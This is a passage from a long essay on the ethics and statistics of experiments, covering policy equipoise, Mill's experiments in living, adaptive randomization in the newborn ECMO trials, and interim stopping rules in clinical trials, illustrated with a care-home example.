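Researchers could also create equipoise just by adding an outcome that nobody has studied. On the dominance view, doubt about whether the hepatitis B vaccine affects neurological development would alone permit the Guinea-Bissau trial, if that effect bore on a basic interest.

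London could reply that each option must still have the support of a reasonable minority of experts. It is hard to imagine experts recommending that a poor family go without $12 a month. But experts who make an overall recommendation have already weighed the outcomes against each other. A doctor who advised against the transplant might have doubted that it worked or cared more about sparing the patient weeks of severe illness.

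### Adding up what matters

A simple alternative is to count the outcomes on which each policy does better, which MacKay calls the *advantage view*. The Zambian grant then beats no grant by three outcomes to none. But counting treats every outcome as equally important and ignores the size of each effect, so a policy could win by slightly improving two minor outcomes while doing much worse on a major one.

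MacKay's own proposal is the *greatest value view*, under which the superior policy is the one that experts can reasonably expect to achieve the more valuable set of *target outcomes*. These are outcomes that a government has a duty of justice to bring about. The value of the set depends on how important each outcome is and how much the policy improves it.

He gives no formula, but the simplest one would multiply each outcome's importance by the size of the effect and add the results. Suppose policy A improves two outcomes of importance 1 by 2 points each, while policy B improves one outcome of importance 5 by 3 points. A wins on the advantage view because it does better on two outcomes and B on only one, but B wins on the greatest value view with a total of 15 to A's 4.

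On the greatest value view, the Zambian grant is better than no grant, so uncertainty can't justify making anyone wait. MacKay reaches the same conclusion about an imagined trial in which one group would get cash, another would get cash plus an information campaign, and a third would get nothing. Nobody knows whether the campaign would help, so equipoise could justify comparing cash with and without it, but researchers would need some other reason to include a group that gets nothing.

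An outcome counts towards a policy's value only if the evidence for a difference passes a threshold. Suppose two policies are otherwise tied, and experts are 70% confident that A does better than B on outcome Z. MacKay says that a government that had to choose now should choose A, but that it may still run a trial, because otherwise it might permanently adopt the worse policy. Assigning people to B is exploration, since A is the best guess. If the better policy on Z is worth 10 points more to each person, the people assigned to B can expect 4 points less than those assigned to A. MacKay thinks the government can defend this to them because B might turn out to be better. The threshold affects how large a loss people may have to accept on these grounds, and MacKay leaves setting it for later work.

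Leaving uncertain outcomes out of the total can also give strange results. Suppose a water treatment is known to prevent mild stomach upsets, and nobody has any idea whether it damages kidneys. Read literally, the greatest value view counts only the stomach upsets and ranks treated water above untreated water, so doubt about kidney damage can't create the equipoise that would justify a trial. MacKay avoids this problem in the Zambian case by adding that the grant is unlikely to harm children enough to cancel its benefits. The view itself should probably require experts to check whether an uncertain outcome could plausibly outweigh the known ones before they set it aside.

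### What a fair lottery leaves unsettled

In 2007, the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas varied the price at which Kenyan clinics sold insecticide-treated bed nets to pregnant women. They randomly assigned each of sixteen clinics to one of four prices, from a 90% subsidy to free. Four more clinics, the control group, didn't get the highly subsidized nets.

Experts agreed that the nets prevent malaria but disagreed about how to get people to use them. Jeffrey Sachs argued that more people would take and use free nets. William Easterly thought people might be more likely to use a net they had paid for. In the trial, more people took and used the nets when they were free, and the result helped persuade Kenya's government to make nets free for pregnant women. Because Sachs and Easterly both wanted less malaria, their disagreement was about a fact that an experiment could test.

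| Test | When one option is superior | Zambian grant or a wait | Free or partly subsidized nets, before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifford | The person prefers it | Grant, for almost any poor family | Free nets, for almost any buyer |
| Dominance view | It does better on every basic interest | Neither | Neither |
| Advantage view | It does better on more target outcomes | Grant | Neither |
| Greatest value view | It achieves a more valuable set of target outcomes | Grant | Neither |

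Gifford's test gives an unhelpful answer about the nets. Almost any woman would rather not pay, but if Easterly had been right, free distribution could have led to more malaria.

Picchio (2025) argues in *What Role Should Equipoise Play in Experimental Development Economics?* that the disagreement among experts made it fair to assign prices at random, because the researchers didn't give anyone a policy that experts knew to be worse. This seems right for the sixteen clinics with subsidized nets. The four control clinics are harder to defend this way, because neither side seems to have thought that withholding the subsidy was best.

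Scarcity might be a better defence of a control group, and the Zambian researchers relied on it. The ministry couldn't pay every eligible household at once, so some had to wait whether or not there was a trial. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018), MacKay treats policy equipoise as a requirement for any government trial. In *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (2020), MacKay treats it as only one possible justification and accepts scarcity as another. But scarcity justifies a lottery only if everyone in it has an equally strong claim and nobody waits longer than the shortage requires. When Mexico introduced school grants in 1998, 314 poor communities started first and 181 waited until autumn 2000. If some of the waiting communities had a stronger claim, the lottery was unfair to them.

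Scarcity could justify a lottery for ten places in a popular singing group, but it would not justify giving a resident a routine that the carer thinks is worse.

Even if random assignment is fair, the trial may be wrong for other reasons. Picchio points out that the Kenyan women agreed to have their haemoglobin measured but did not agree to researchers varying the price of nets. Experiments like this can also put bystanders at risk. Nets partly protect people who don't use them, so where fewer women got nets, their neighbours may have lost some protection too.

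Picchio also holds that economists, unlike doctors, have no special duty to provide care to the people they study, except perhaps in emergencies. Economists still have a duty not to harm those people, and officials who help with a trial remain bound by the government's duty to treat people fairly. The carer is more like a doctor than an economist. If a nursing home randomly assigned sixty residents to two routines that the staff disagreed about, equipoise might show that the home had treated them all fairly, but not that the carers had done enough for a resident who hates early mornings.

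### Who could be the experts

On the greatest value view, somebody has to decide which outcomes matter and how much. MacKay thinks researchers are well placed to judge a policy's effects, but that the rest requires difficult moral judgements. He suggests three sources of help, each with a weakness:

- Political philosophers have theories about what governments owe people. They disagree about principles, although they often support similar policies, such as universal health insurance.
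- Surveys can show what officials and the people affected care about, but some answers will be ill-informed or inconsistent.
- Public deliberation, in citizens' juries or through democratic lawmaking, lets people exchange reasons. But juries struggle to represent a large population, and laws may reflect the views of elites.

MacKay would combine these sources so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. This seems reasonable for a government, which has to choose one policy for millions of people who disagree. He also expects researchers will rarely have to compare policies that each do better on a different important outcome.

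Carers routinely have to make such comparisons, though, because almost any change that gives a resident more company also gives them less quiet. Knowing what residents value on average doesn't help much either, because even if most care more about company than sleep, this resident might not.

The carer has no profession to consult and has to piece the answer together from what several people know. Residents who already follow Routine B know what it is like, and the daughter knows what her parent used to enjoy. The resident knows how the present routine feels and will have to live with the new one.

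### Whether asking comes before trying

People might have authority over their own values because they know them best, or because they have a right to decide about their own lives. The two reasons imply different things for the carer.

People usually know their own values best, but not perfectly, as Dorothy's unexpected liking for puzzles showed. If that knowledge were the only reason to ask, the carer could skip the question whenever the answer was too unreliable to be useful, as in the earlier calculation for stays of six weeks or more.

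People can have a right to decide even when they are wrong, just as badly informed voters still have a vote. The carer can respect this right by asking the resident both "Do you think you would like Routine B?" and "Would you be willing to try it for a week?" The first answer is a prediction, which the carer may reasonably discount. The trial can go ahead only if the resident gives permission by saying yes to the second question, which they might do even after saying no to the first.

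If a resident can answer, then, the carer should normally ask permission before trying something. The rule needs some exceptions, because asking before every cup of tea would soon become annoying, and a resident can tell the carer to use their own judgement about small things. The resident's authority also doesn't extend to other people's lives, so if early singing wakes the person next door, that person should have a say too.

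The case for asking for a prediction first is weaker. If the resident has already agreed to a trial that is cheap and easy to stop, another interview about what they expect to enjoy may only waste their time.

### Whether an experiment can settle a disagreement about values

Doctors who disagreed about bone marrow transplants for breast cancer may have been weighing length of life against the burdens of treatment. Suppose everyone puts these burdens at 12 points, but people value an extra month of life at anywhere from 2 to 6 points. If a trial finds that the transplant adds less than two months, everyone will reject it. If it adds more than six months, everyone will accept it. If it adds between two and six months, people will still disagree even if the trial is perfect, but each patient will know how much extra life she would get in exchange for the burdens.

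The real trial found that the transplant had no advantage over standard chemotherapy, and London credits it with helping to end a decade of debate. Nobody had to agree on the value of a month of life, because the transplant provided no extra months to weigh against its burdens.

An experiment can also reveal what a particular person values, since that is a fact about them. Suppose the daughter thinks her parent would enjoy more company, while the night nurse thinks the parent would prefer quiet. A week of Routine B would give them both some evidence. But if the daughter thinks her parent *ought* to care more about company, the parent's reaction to B can't show whether she is right.

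This creates a problem for policy equipoise. MacKay draws on Peter Stone's argument that lotteries are a legitimate way to choose when reasons don't favour any option. He would let a government assign policies at random if experts know how well each policy achieves two outcomes but reasonably disagree about which balance between them is more just. Picchio, following Freedman, would add that a trial must have a realistic chance of resolving the disagreement. If experts agree about all the effects and disagree only about their importance, a lottery might be fair, but it wouldn't teach them anything relevant, so the government needs a vote more than a trial.

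### Experiments in living

The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people could also learn what is worth valuing by living in different ways. In *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he observes that people are as fallible about how to live as about what to believe. He therefore wants society to allow "different experiments of living", as long as they don't injure others, so that people can find out in practice what each way of life is worth.

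*John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson, 1991) treats Mill's own life as an experiment of this kind. Mill's father brought him up on the ideas of Jeremy Bentham, who measured the good by the quantity of pleasure. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he was working for came about. He realized he wouldn't, and fell into a depression. He later credited Wordsworth's poetry with helping him recover. *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (Schliesser, 2024) summarizes Anderson's reading, in which Mill's life tested a conception of the good and gave him empirical grounds for ranking some goods above others.

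If this is right, asking people what they value can't always replace trying things out. Before his depression, Mill would presumably have answered a survey about his values sincerely and in Bentham's terms, because he hadn't yet had the experiences that made him doubt those terms. A resident who has spent years alone might say just as sincerely that company doesn't matter to them.

Mill's case is weak evidence about the good life in general. It is one life with no comparison group, and his depression might have come more from his exhausting education than from Bentham's theory. The experience may also have been transformative, so that Mill judged his old values by standards he had only just acquired. The case is stronger evidence that someone can be wrong about which way of life will satisfy them and find out only by living it.

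The usual reply is that Mill was defending people who experiment on themselves. His chapter calls for people to test ways of life "when any one thinks fit to try them", and Schliesser finds this idea of an experiment strikingly first-personal. Mill's argument supports a resident who wants to try Routine B against a home that won't allow it, but it doesn't justify the carer imposing B on someone to find out whether they like it.

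Mill's own case is less clear-cut, because his father chose the upbringing that Anderson treats as part of the experiment, and Mill judged the result. Parents can hardly avoid making such choices for a young child, but a carer doesn't have that excuse with an adult who can answer. The carer can suggest B, make it easy to stop, and let the resident judge how it went. In a home where people live in different ways, the resident can also watch a neighbour try the singing group before deciding whether to join.

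## What trials and simulations show about adaptive randomization

Once an experiment is permissible, its designers have to decide how many people get each option. Most clinical trials fix the odds at the start, usually at fifty-fifty. *Adaptive randomization* changes the odds during the trial so that more participants get the option that is doing better so far.

Thompson sampling was the first such method. A simpler one, *play-the-winner*, followed in the 1950s and 1960s, as Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) recount in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*. If a treatment succeeds, the next patient gets it too, and if it fails, the next patient gets the other one. This leaves nothing to chance, so a doctor who knows the last result also knows the next assignment and can choose whom to enrol accordingly. In 1978, L. J. Wei and S. Durham restored the element of chance by means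 of an imaginary urn:

1. Put one ball in the urn for each treatment.
2. Draw a ball, give the next patient that treatment, and put the ball back.
3. If the treatment succeeds, add another ball for it. If it fails, add a ball for the other treatment.
4. Repeat for the next patient.

If treatments A and B fail at rates q_A and q_B, the share of patients who get A approaches q_B/(q_A + q_B) over time. When A fails 20% of the time and B fails 80% of the time, 80% of patients get A, the better treatment. When the failure rates are 65% for A and 75% for B, only 54% get A.

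The urn method looks like a compromise between caring for patients and learning from them. Each result slightly changes the next patient's odds of getting each treatment, and the trial continues. Under Fried's rule, a trial would end as soon as the doctor preferred one treatment, while with fixed odds, early results would not affect later patients' chances of getting either treatment.

### The newborn ECMO trials

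The first well-known trial to use the urn tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns whose lungs were failing. ECMO uses a modified heart-lung machine to add oxygen to blood outside the body and return it, which gives the lungs time to recover. Robert Bartlett, a surgeon at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues had been using it on infants close to death. Of the 40 who weighed more than two kilograms at birth, 28 survived.

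In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) say they felt they had to run a randomized trial but were reluctant to withhold a treatment that might save lives. They enrolled infants with at least an 80% chance of dying on conventional treatment. The urn suited them because they usually knew within days whether a treatment had worked.

| Infant | Balls in the urn (ECMO, conventional) | Chance of ECMO | Treatment drawn | Result |
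|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | ECMO | Survived |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | Conventional | Died |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | ECMO | Survived |
| 4 | 4, 1 | 80% | ECMO | Survived |
| 10 | 10, 1 | 91% | ECMO | Survived |

Infants 5 to 9 were also assigned to ECMO and survived. By then the researchers had added ten ECMO balls, which was their signal to stop randomizing, and they gave ECMO to two more infants. All eleven infants on ECMO survived, although one had a brain haemorrhage that caused severe damage. The only infant on conventional treatment died.

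Bartlett and colleagues concluded that they had proved ECMO improves survival. Many doctors disagreed, for reasons that Ware, a biostatistician at Harvard, gives in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (1989). Only one infant had received conventional treatment, and he was the sickest in the trial. If ECMO could not have saved him either, the trial provided no evidence that it was better. Bartlett's team said that such infants had rarely survived in the past, but didn't publish the records. Another hospital reported that all 15 of its infants with the same condition had survived on a modified form of conventional ventilation.

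The imbalance was partly bad luck. After the first two results, even if ECMO never failed, there was a 3 in 11 chance that the next eight infants would all be assigned to it. Bartlett and colleagues wrote afterwards that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. With three pairs, the chance after the same two results would have been 1 in 13. But a less lopsided trial would have put more infants on the conventional treatment, which the researchers were trying to spare them.

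Ware and doctors at two Boston hospitals tried a different compromise. They randomized infants at equal odds until four had died in either group, and then gave all later infants the other treatment. To choose the limit, they calculated how likely the trial was to detect a difference if 20% of infants survived on conventional treatment and 80% on ECMO. A limit of three deaths per group gave a 55% chance, four gave 77%, and five gave 84%.

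In the randomized phase, which began in February 1986, all nine infants on ECMO survived and four of the ten on conventional treatment died. The team then gave ECMO to 20 more infants, of whom 19 survived. Some colleagues thought the randomization should have continued, because the infants in the second phase had no comparison group.

The Boston results also show why a comparison group matters. In the hospitals' own records, 11 of 13 similar infants had died on conventional treatment, but 6 of 10 survived on it during the trial. ECMO would have seemed to save about 80 more infants in every hundred if judged against the old records, rather than the roughly 40 more it saved compared with conventional treatment in the trial.

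British researchers then ran a much larger trial that gave each infant an equal chance of either treatment. Of 93 infants assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of 92 assigned to conventional care. The organizers stopped recruiting early, in November 1995, because ECMO was clearly better. If infants assigned to conventional care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer would have died. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation for severe respiratory failure in newborn infants* (Elbourne, 2002) combined these three trials with another American one and found that ECMO cut the risk of death by more than half. According to the review, two of the four trials had unusual designs that made them hard to interpret.

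The Michigan trial was good for its participants, since eleven of the twelve got the treatment that proved better. It also persuaded some doctors, and *The Story of ECMO*, a later retrospective, calls it the critical trial in making ECMO standard practice. But other doctors were still unsure enough after it to keep randomizing infants for another decade, and 58 infants died in the conventional groups of the Boston and British trials. A first trial with a few more infants on conventional treatment might have prevented some of those deaths.

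The controversy also put researchers off the method. A 2025 review by Wilson, Julious and colleagues, *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found no trials planned with adaptive randomization between the Michigan trial and 2003. Robertson and colleagues mention one exception, a 1994 trial of the antidepressant fluoxetine, which used the urn only after an initial period of ordinary randomization.

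### Whether fewer people do badly

In 2015, the ethicists Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman argued that adaptive trials of two treatments may not protect their own participants. They said unequal groups reduce a trial's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference between the treatments, so the trial needs more people. A smaller share of participants may get the worse treatment, but the total number who do badly may not fall.

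If results vary equally in both groups and a share w of participants gets treatment A, the number of participants needed is proportional to 1/[w(1 − w)]. If 100 are enough with equal groups, a 2:1 split needs about 113 and a 9:1 split needs 278.

Several simulations support the argument. Lee, Chen and Yin found in *Worth Adapting?* that equal randomization generally needs fewer patients than adaptive randomization and leaves fewer without a response. In one scenario simulated by Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, the treatments worked for 20% and 40% of patients. About 92.4 patients failed to respond under equal randomization, compared with 92.9 or 93.5 under two versions of an adaptive method.

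Korn and Freidlin had tested only one kind of adaptive method. In 2011, three statisticians wrote a reply comparing four methods, each at the sample size it needed for 80% power. They missed the journal's deadline, and the reply appeared in *A historical note* by Zhu, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026). The table shows the results for treatments that succeed 30% and 60% of the time. The last column multiplies the number of patients on the worse treatment by 0.3, the difference in success rates.

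| Method | Patients needed | Patients on the worse treatment | All failures | Failures due to the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 68 | 34 | 37.4 | 10.2 |
| Fixed 2:1 odds | 76 | 25 | 38.0 | 7.6 |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 70 | 22 | 34.6 | 6.7 |
| Hu and Zhang's method | 66 | 27 | 34.5 | 8.1 |

Tempered Thompson sampling, which Korn and Freidlin tested, changes the assignment odds less drastically than Thompson's original rule. Hu and Zhang's method steers the group sizes towards a chosen ratio. Both methods led to about three fewer failures than equal odds did.

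Counting all failures is also slightly unfair to larger trials, because the eight extra patients in the 2:1 trial would have been ill anyway and some would have done badly outside it. The last column counts only the failures that the better treatment would have prevented. Every unequal method results in fewer of these failures than equal odds.

Counting patients outside the trial can reverse the ranking. Suppose the trial enrols one in every hundred people with the illness, and half of the others get the worse treatment until the result arrives. Each extra participant then delays the result for about a hundred patients, which leads to about 15 more failures. Tempered Thompson sampling needs four more participants than Hu and Zhang's method, so it prevents one or two failures inside the trial but causes about 60 more outside it. For a rare disease, where almost every patient is in the trial,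 tempered Thompson sampling would be the better choice.

Hey and Kimmelman's premise about power isn't always true either. *Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (2025) points out that equal groups give the most power only if results vary equally in both. Otherwise, the more variable group needs more patients. When each result is a success or a failure, results vary most if the success rate is near 50%. The most powerful split therefore gives 60% of patients the better treatment if the two success rates are 10% and 30%, but the worse treatment if they are 70% and 90%.

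### Bad luck and changes over time

An early run of bad luck for the better treatment can lead adaptive randomization to assign more patients to the worse one. Peter Thall and colleagues simulated trials of up to 200 patients and found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one. Robertson and colleagues repeated the simulations with more methods, using treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%.

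| Method, with 200 patients | Average successes | Chance that the worse group is larger by more than 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss for each patient | 60 | 7% |
| Urn | 61 | 1% |
| Tempered Thompson sampling | 63 | 4% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% |
| Better treatment for everyone | 70 | 0% |

The urn almost never produces a large imbalance toward the worse treatment here, but it adds only one success in 200 patients. Thompson sampling gets half of the possible benefit on average, but in the worst 2.5% of simulated trials it gave at least 191 of the 200 patients the worse treatment. With 654 patients, Thompson sampling's chance of a large imbalance toward the worse treatment falls to 4%, and it achieves 220 of a possible 229 successes.

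The tempered version reduces the swings by giving the next patient treatment A with probability P^c/[P^c + (1 − P)^c], where P is the current probability that A is better. The exponent c rises from almost zero for the first patient to one half for the last. If P is 90% at the end of the trial, the last patient has a 75% chance of getting A, compared with 90% under Thompson sampling.

Adaptive randomization can also mislead when the mix of patients changes during a trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good. The first hundred patients are quite sick, half of them get each treatment, and 40% recover. The next hundred are healthier and 60% recover, but by then 80 of them are getting treatment A. In total, 52% recover on A and 46% on B, because a larger share of A's patients came from the healthier group.

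Robertson and colleagues describe a simulation showing that changes in the success rate during a trial can greatly increase the number of false positives, which are trials that find a difference where none exists. The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 5%. When the success rate rose by 24 percentage points, the tempered version of Thompson sampling produced about 15% false positives, and a method designed to benefit participants as much as possible produced nearly 25%. A method that kept the groups more balanced stayed close to 5%.

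Statisticians can correct for changes over time. They can rerun the adaptive assignments many times, keeping each patient's result fixed, and count how often a difference as large as the observed one appears, though this test is often less likely to detect a real difference. They can also adjust for when each patient joined, as REMAP-CAP, a large trial of pneumonia and Covid-19 treatments, planned to do in 13-week blocks. But 53 of the 64 sets of trial results that Wilson and colleagues examined did not account for changes over time.

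False positives are a central concern for regulators too. *The Real-World Ethics of Adaptive-Design Clinical Trials* (2017) reports that a 2016 American law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to help companies use adaptive methods. FDA guidance from 2019 covers using simulations to plan these trials. Researchers simulate many trials in which the treatments are equally good, count how often their analysis wrongly favors one, and make the analysis stricter if that happens too often. Robertson and colleagues caution that the results don't guarantee anything about conditions the researchers didn't simulate.

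### Trials with more than two treatments

The case for adapting is stronger when there are many options, because equal odds give most people something other than the best one. Suppose a trial compares four new drugs with the standard treatment in 200 patients. Equal odds put 40 in each group. If the researchers can recognize the three weaker drugs early and give each of them to only 20 patients, they can put 70 on the best drug and 70 on the standard treatment. They can then compare those two as precisely as they could in an equally divided trial of 350 patients.

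In practice, researchers may not recognize the weaker drugs in time. In simulations of five-group trials by Kyle Wathen and Thall, several common adaptive methods were much less likely than equal randomization to select a superior treatment. But other researchers found that a method aimed at an efficient ratio raised power by two to four percentage points in three-group trials. Some designers fix the share of patients on the standard treatment, because every comparison uses that group.

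Wilson and colleagues found 65 trials planned with adaptive randomization up to October 2023, and most of those with a known number of groups had more than two. They report that trials with results used on average 22% fewer participants than planned, and that none put more people on the least effective treatment. However, most of the trials could also stop early or drop treatments, so adaptive randomization may not explain these results. One trial's 92% reduction came from closing after it had recruited four people with a rare condition. Only 14 sets of results allowed a clear comparison between the most and least effective treatments.

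### What the changing odds mean

Suppose early results favour treatment A, and an adaptive trial lowers the next patient's chance of getting B to 20%. The statistician Richard Royall objected that if the evidence is strong enough to lower the chance of getting B, the doctor should give the next patient treatment A rather than randomize.

Sim (2019) develops this objection in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, disputing the common defense that adaptive trials put the individual patient first. Sim argues that a patient assigned to B gets a treatment despite evidence against it in the researchers' own data, and gains nothing from most others getting A. Researchers who appeal to what most participants get are relying on *collective ethics*, which judges a trial by total benefit and harm.

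Sim thinks adaptive trials do badly by that standard too, because they may need so many more participants that more people get the worse treatment overall. That is possible, but in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, 22 and 27 patients got the worse treatment in the adaptive trials, compared with 34 under equal odds. A better objection on collective grounds would be that a longer trial delays the answer for everyone else.

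Sim also asks whether it is fair to give later participants better odds. The first infant in Michigan had a 50% chance of ECMO and the tenth had a 91% chance. Participants can't all wait for better odds, because someone has to go first and the sickest may die waiting. The statistician Christopher Palmer answered that future patients always get better medical treatment than current ones. Sim replies that researchers choose how a trial distributes its benefits, so they have to justify the difference. They could point out that fixed odds would have lowered the tenth infant's chances without improving the first infant's.

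In *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* (2017), London treats the odds as a model of an ideal medical profession and rejects the assumption behind Royall's objection, that the odds express what one doctor believes. Suppose half of all experts recommend A and half recommend B. A patient who sees a randomly chosen expert has an even chance of getting either. After good results for A, 80% of the experts recommend it, so the next patient has an 80% chance of getting A. A patient who is assigned B still gets what a competent expert would have recommended, so clinical equipoise allows the trial to continue.

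A critic might combine all the experts into one imaginary doctor by averaging their opinions. This doctor would now prefer A, so Royall's objection would apply again. London replies that averaging sensible opinions can produce a senseless one. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance that A is better and a 90% chance of rain in Beijing, while another puts both at 10%. Neither thinks the rain has anything to do with whether A is better. The averaged doctor gives A a 50% chance of being better, but would raise this to 82% on learning that it rained in Beijing.

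London's model shows why unequal odds can be permissible, but real trials base their odds on results without checking what experts think. In the Michigan trial, the tenth infant had a 91% chance of being assigned to ECMO, while experts elsewhere remained deeply divided. Following London's model more closely would have kept the odds nearer to even and put more infants on conventional treatment.

### Adapting to one resident and to many

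A carer learning what one resident enjoys, for that resident's own benefit, has more reason to adapt than a drug researcher does, because nobody else is waiting for the result. The carer also doesn't need to convince a sceptical profession, so they can accept less certainty in return for fewer bad weeks for the resident.

This may also help explain why Thompson sampling is popular in machine learning but rare in medicine. A website only has to choose good headlines, but a drug trial also has to produce evidence that convinces doctors.

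The urn suits this purpose less well. For the resident who enjoys singing nine times in ten and gardening six times in ten, the urn settles at four singing sessions for every gardening session, while Thompson sampling would eventually choose singing almost every time. Some residents might prefer the urn's mixture because they like variety, but then the carer should count variety as something the resident values.

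A carer with twenty activities to choose from has even more reason to adapt. Trying each one three times would take 60 sessions, many spent on things the resident clearly disliked the first time. But one bad session shouldn't rule out an activity. To avoid adapting too soon, nearly nine in ten of the trials that Wilson and colleagues found began with a *burn-in*, a period when the odds of receiving each treatment stay fixed, which typically covered about a fifth of the participants. The carer could likewise offer each promising activity twice before favouring any of them.

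According to *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics* (Hey, 2019), adapting is worthwhile only if early results arrive quickly compared with the length of the trial and predict the results that matter. The carer easily meets the first condition, since a resident may react to a singing group within minutes. By contrast, in half of the trials in Wilson and colleagues' review, the main result took eight weeks or more to observe.

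The second is harder to meet. Someone may be shy at the first three singing sessions and love the tenth, so a carer who adapts to early reactions would give up too soon. A new resident may also enjoy everything more as they settle in. Whatever the carer offers most in later weeks will then look better than it is, just as treatment A looked better when the patients became healthier.

Adapting from one resident to the next is riskier, because tastes vary more from person to person than most drug responses do. Suppose 70% of residents are happier with Routine B and 30% with Routine A, and a home uses the urn to assign each newcomer a routine. In the long run, 70% of newcomers get B, and 58% get the routine that suits them. Giving everyone B would suit 70%. If newcomers' answers about which routine they prefer are right 80% of the time, asking them and following their answers would suit 80% of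 each group. Earlier residents' experiences can still help the carer decide what to offer first.

The carer may still have to persuade somebody. If the daughter favours B and the night nurse favours A, eleven good weeks of B and one bad week of A probably won't settle their disagreement, especially if the resident had a cold during the week of A.

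## What trial records show about when to stop

Someone also has to decide when to stop an experiment, and that decision can bias the result. Suppose Routine B is no better than Routine A, and the home alternates them so that each pair of days is equally likely to favour either one. If the staff count the results only after ten pairs, B has a 38% chance of being ahead. If the daughter, who favours B, can stop the experiment as soon as B is ahead, she has a 75% chance of stopping it with B ahead within ten pairs.

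Clinical trials have the same problem. Researchers usually call a difference between two treatments statistically significant if equally good treatments would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. A trial that tests for a difference once, at the end, therefore has a 5% risk of a false positive. An *interim analysis* is a test done while the trial is still running. If researchers stop at the first significant result, each interim analysis adds another chance of a false positive. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues showing that five equally spaced analyses raise the risk to 14.2% and a hundred raise it to 37.4%.

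Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The risk is lower within one trial because each analysis includes all the earlier patients, so its result tends to resemble the previous one.

Early results are also unstable. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of two equally good treatments. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well on one treatment and 29 on the other, a significant difference of 11 percentage points. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but because the groups were larger, the difference was only 4.5 percentage points and no longer significant.

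### Stricter standards for early results

Researchers can keep the overall risk at 5% by demanding stronger evidence at each analysis. They express the evidence as a *p-value*, the probability that equally good treatments would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. A *stopping boundary* sets how low the p-value must be at each analysis for the trial to stop. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives these boundaries for five analyses:

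| Analysis | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 (final) | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a positive result at the end. A final p-value of 0.03 is significant under O'Brien–Fleming but not under Pocock, and many doctors would find it hard to accept that such a result doesn't count.

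The choice of boundary also affects how many patients a trial needs. Suppose a trial with a single analysis would need 100 patients. With three analyses, it would need at most 115 under Pocock's boundary and 102 under O'Brien–Fleming. If the treatment works as well as the researchers expect, the average is 72 under Pocock's boundary and 80 under O'Brien–Fleming.

Both methods originally required researchers to fix the number and timing of the analyses in advance. In 1983, Lan and DeMets introduced *alpha spending*, which adjusts the boundary if an analysis happens earlier or later than planned. It works only if the results so far don't influence the timing, so it wouldn't help the daughter, who stops when she likes the score.

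A Brazilian trial used this method to test whether mechanically removing a blood clot helps stroke patients. The researchers planned to enrol 690 people. When 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up, the p-value was 0.004, below the boundary of 0.0125 for that analysis, and the researchers stopped enrolling. By then 221 patients had joined, and including all of them hardly changed the estimated benefit.

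### Benefit, harm and futility

Researchers may stop a trial for *benefit* because one treatment is clearly better, or for *harm* because a treatment is injuring patients. They may also stop for *futility*, when the trial is unlikely to show a difference even if it continues.

To judge futility, statisticians often calculate *conditional power*, the probability of a significant result at the end given the results so far. The answer depends on what they assume about the remaining patients. Suppose a trial began with an 80% chance of detecting the benefit its designers hoped for, and halfway through there is no difference between the groups. If the treatment is as good as they hoped, the trial still has about a 21% chance of ending with a significant result in its favour. If the treatment has no effect, as the first half suggests, the chance is about 0.3%. According to Ciolino and colleagues,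 researchers typically consider a trial futile when conditional power is below 10% to 20%.

In a trial of intensive blood sugar control after a stroke, researchers stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. Of those on intensive control, 20.5% had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% on standard control. Stopping for futility makes researchers more likely to miss a real benefit, but it doesn't increase the risk of a false positive.

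### Who sees the interim results

An investigator who knows that treatment B is ahead may hesitate to enrol patients who could be assigned to A, or may judge ambiguous outcomes in B's favour. Large trials therefore often have an independent monitoring committee, which sees the results for each group and recommends whether to continue. Draft FDA guidance from 2024 would keep those results even from the steering committee that oversees the trial, according to Clinical Leader (2024).

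Freedman objected to doctors agreeing to remain ignorant of interim results, but his own standard of clinical equipoise weakens the objection. If the results are too weak to change expert opinion, a doctor who saw them would still be free to enrol patients. If they are strong enough to end the disagreement among experts, the committee can stop the trial. Someone has to look at the results to tell which is the case, but it doesn't have to be the patient's doctor.

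Ciolino and colleagues want committees to treat stopping boundaries as guidelines and consider them alongside everything else known about the trial. Freedman similarly asked whether a trial with a strong trend must continue out of "blind fealty to an arbitrary statistical bench mark".

### How much early stopping exaggerates

Even a trial that follows its stopping boundary is most likely to stop early when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured this bias by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials that addressed the same 63 questions and had not stopped early. Reviewers who couldn't see the results decided which trials were similar enough to compare.

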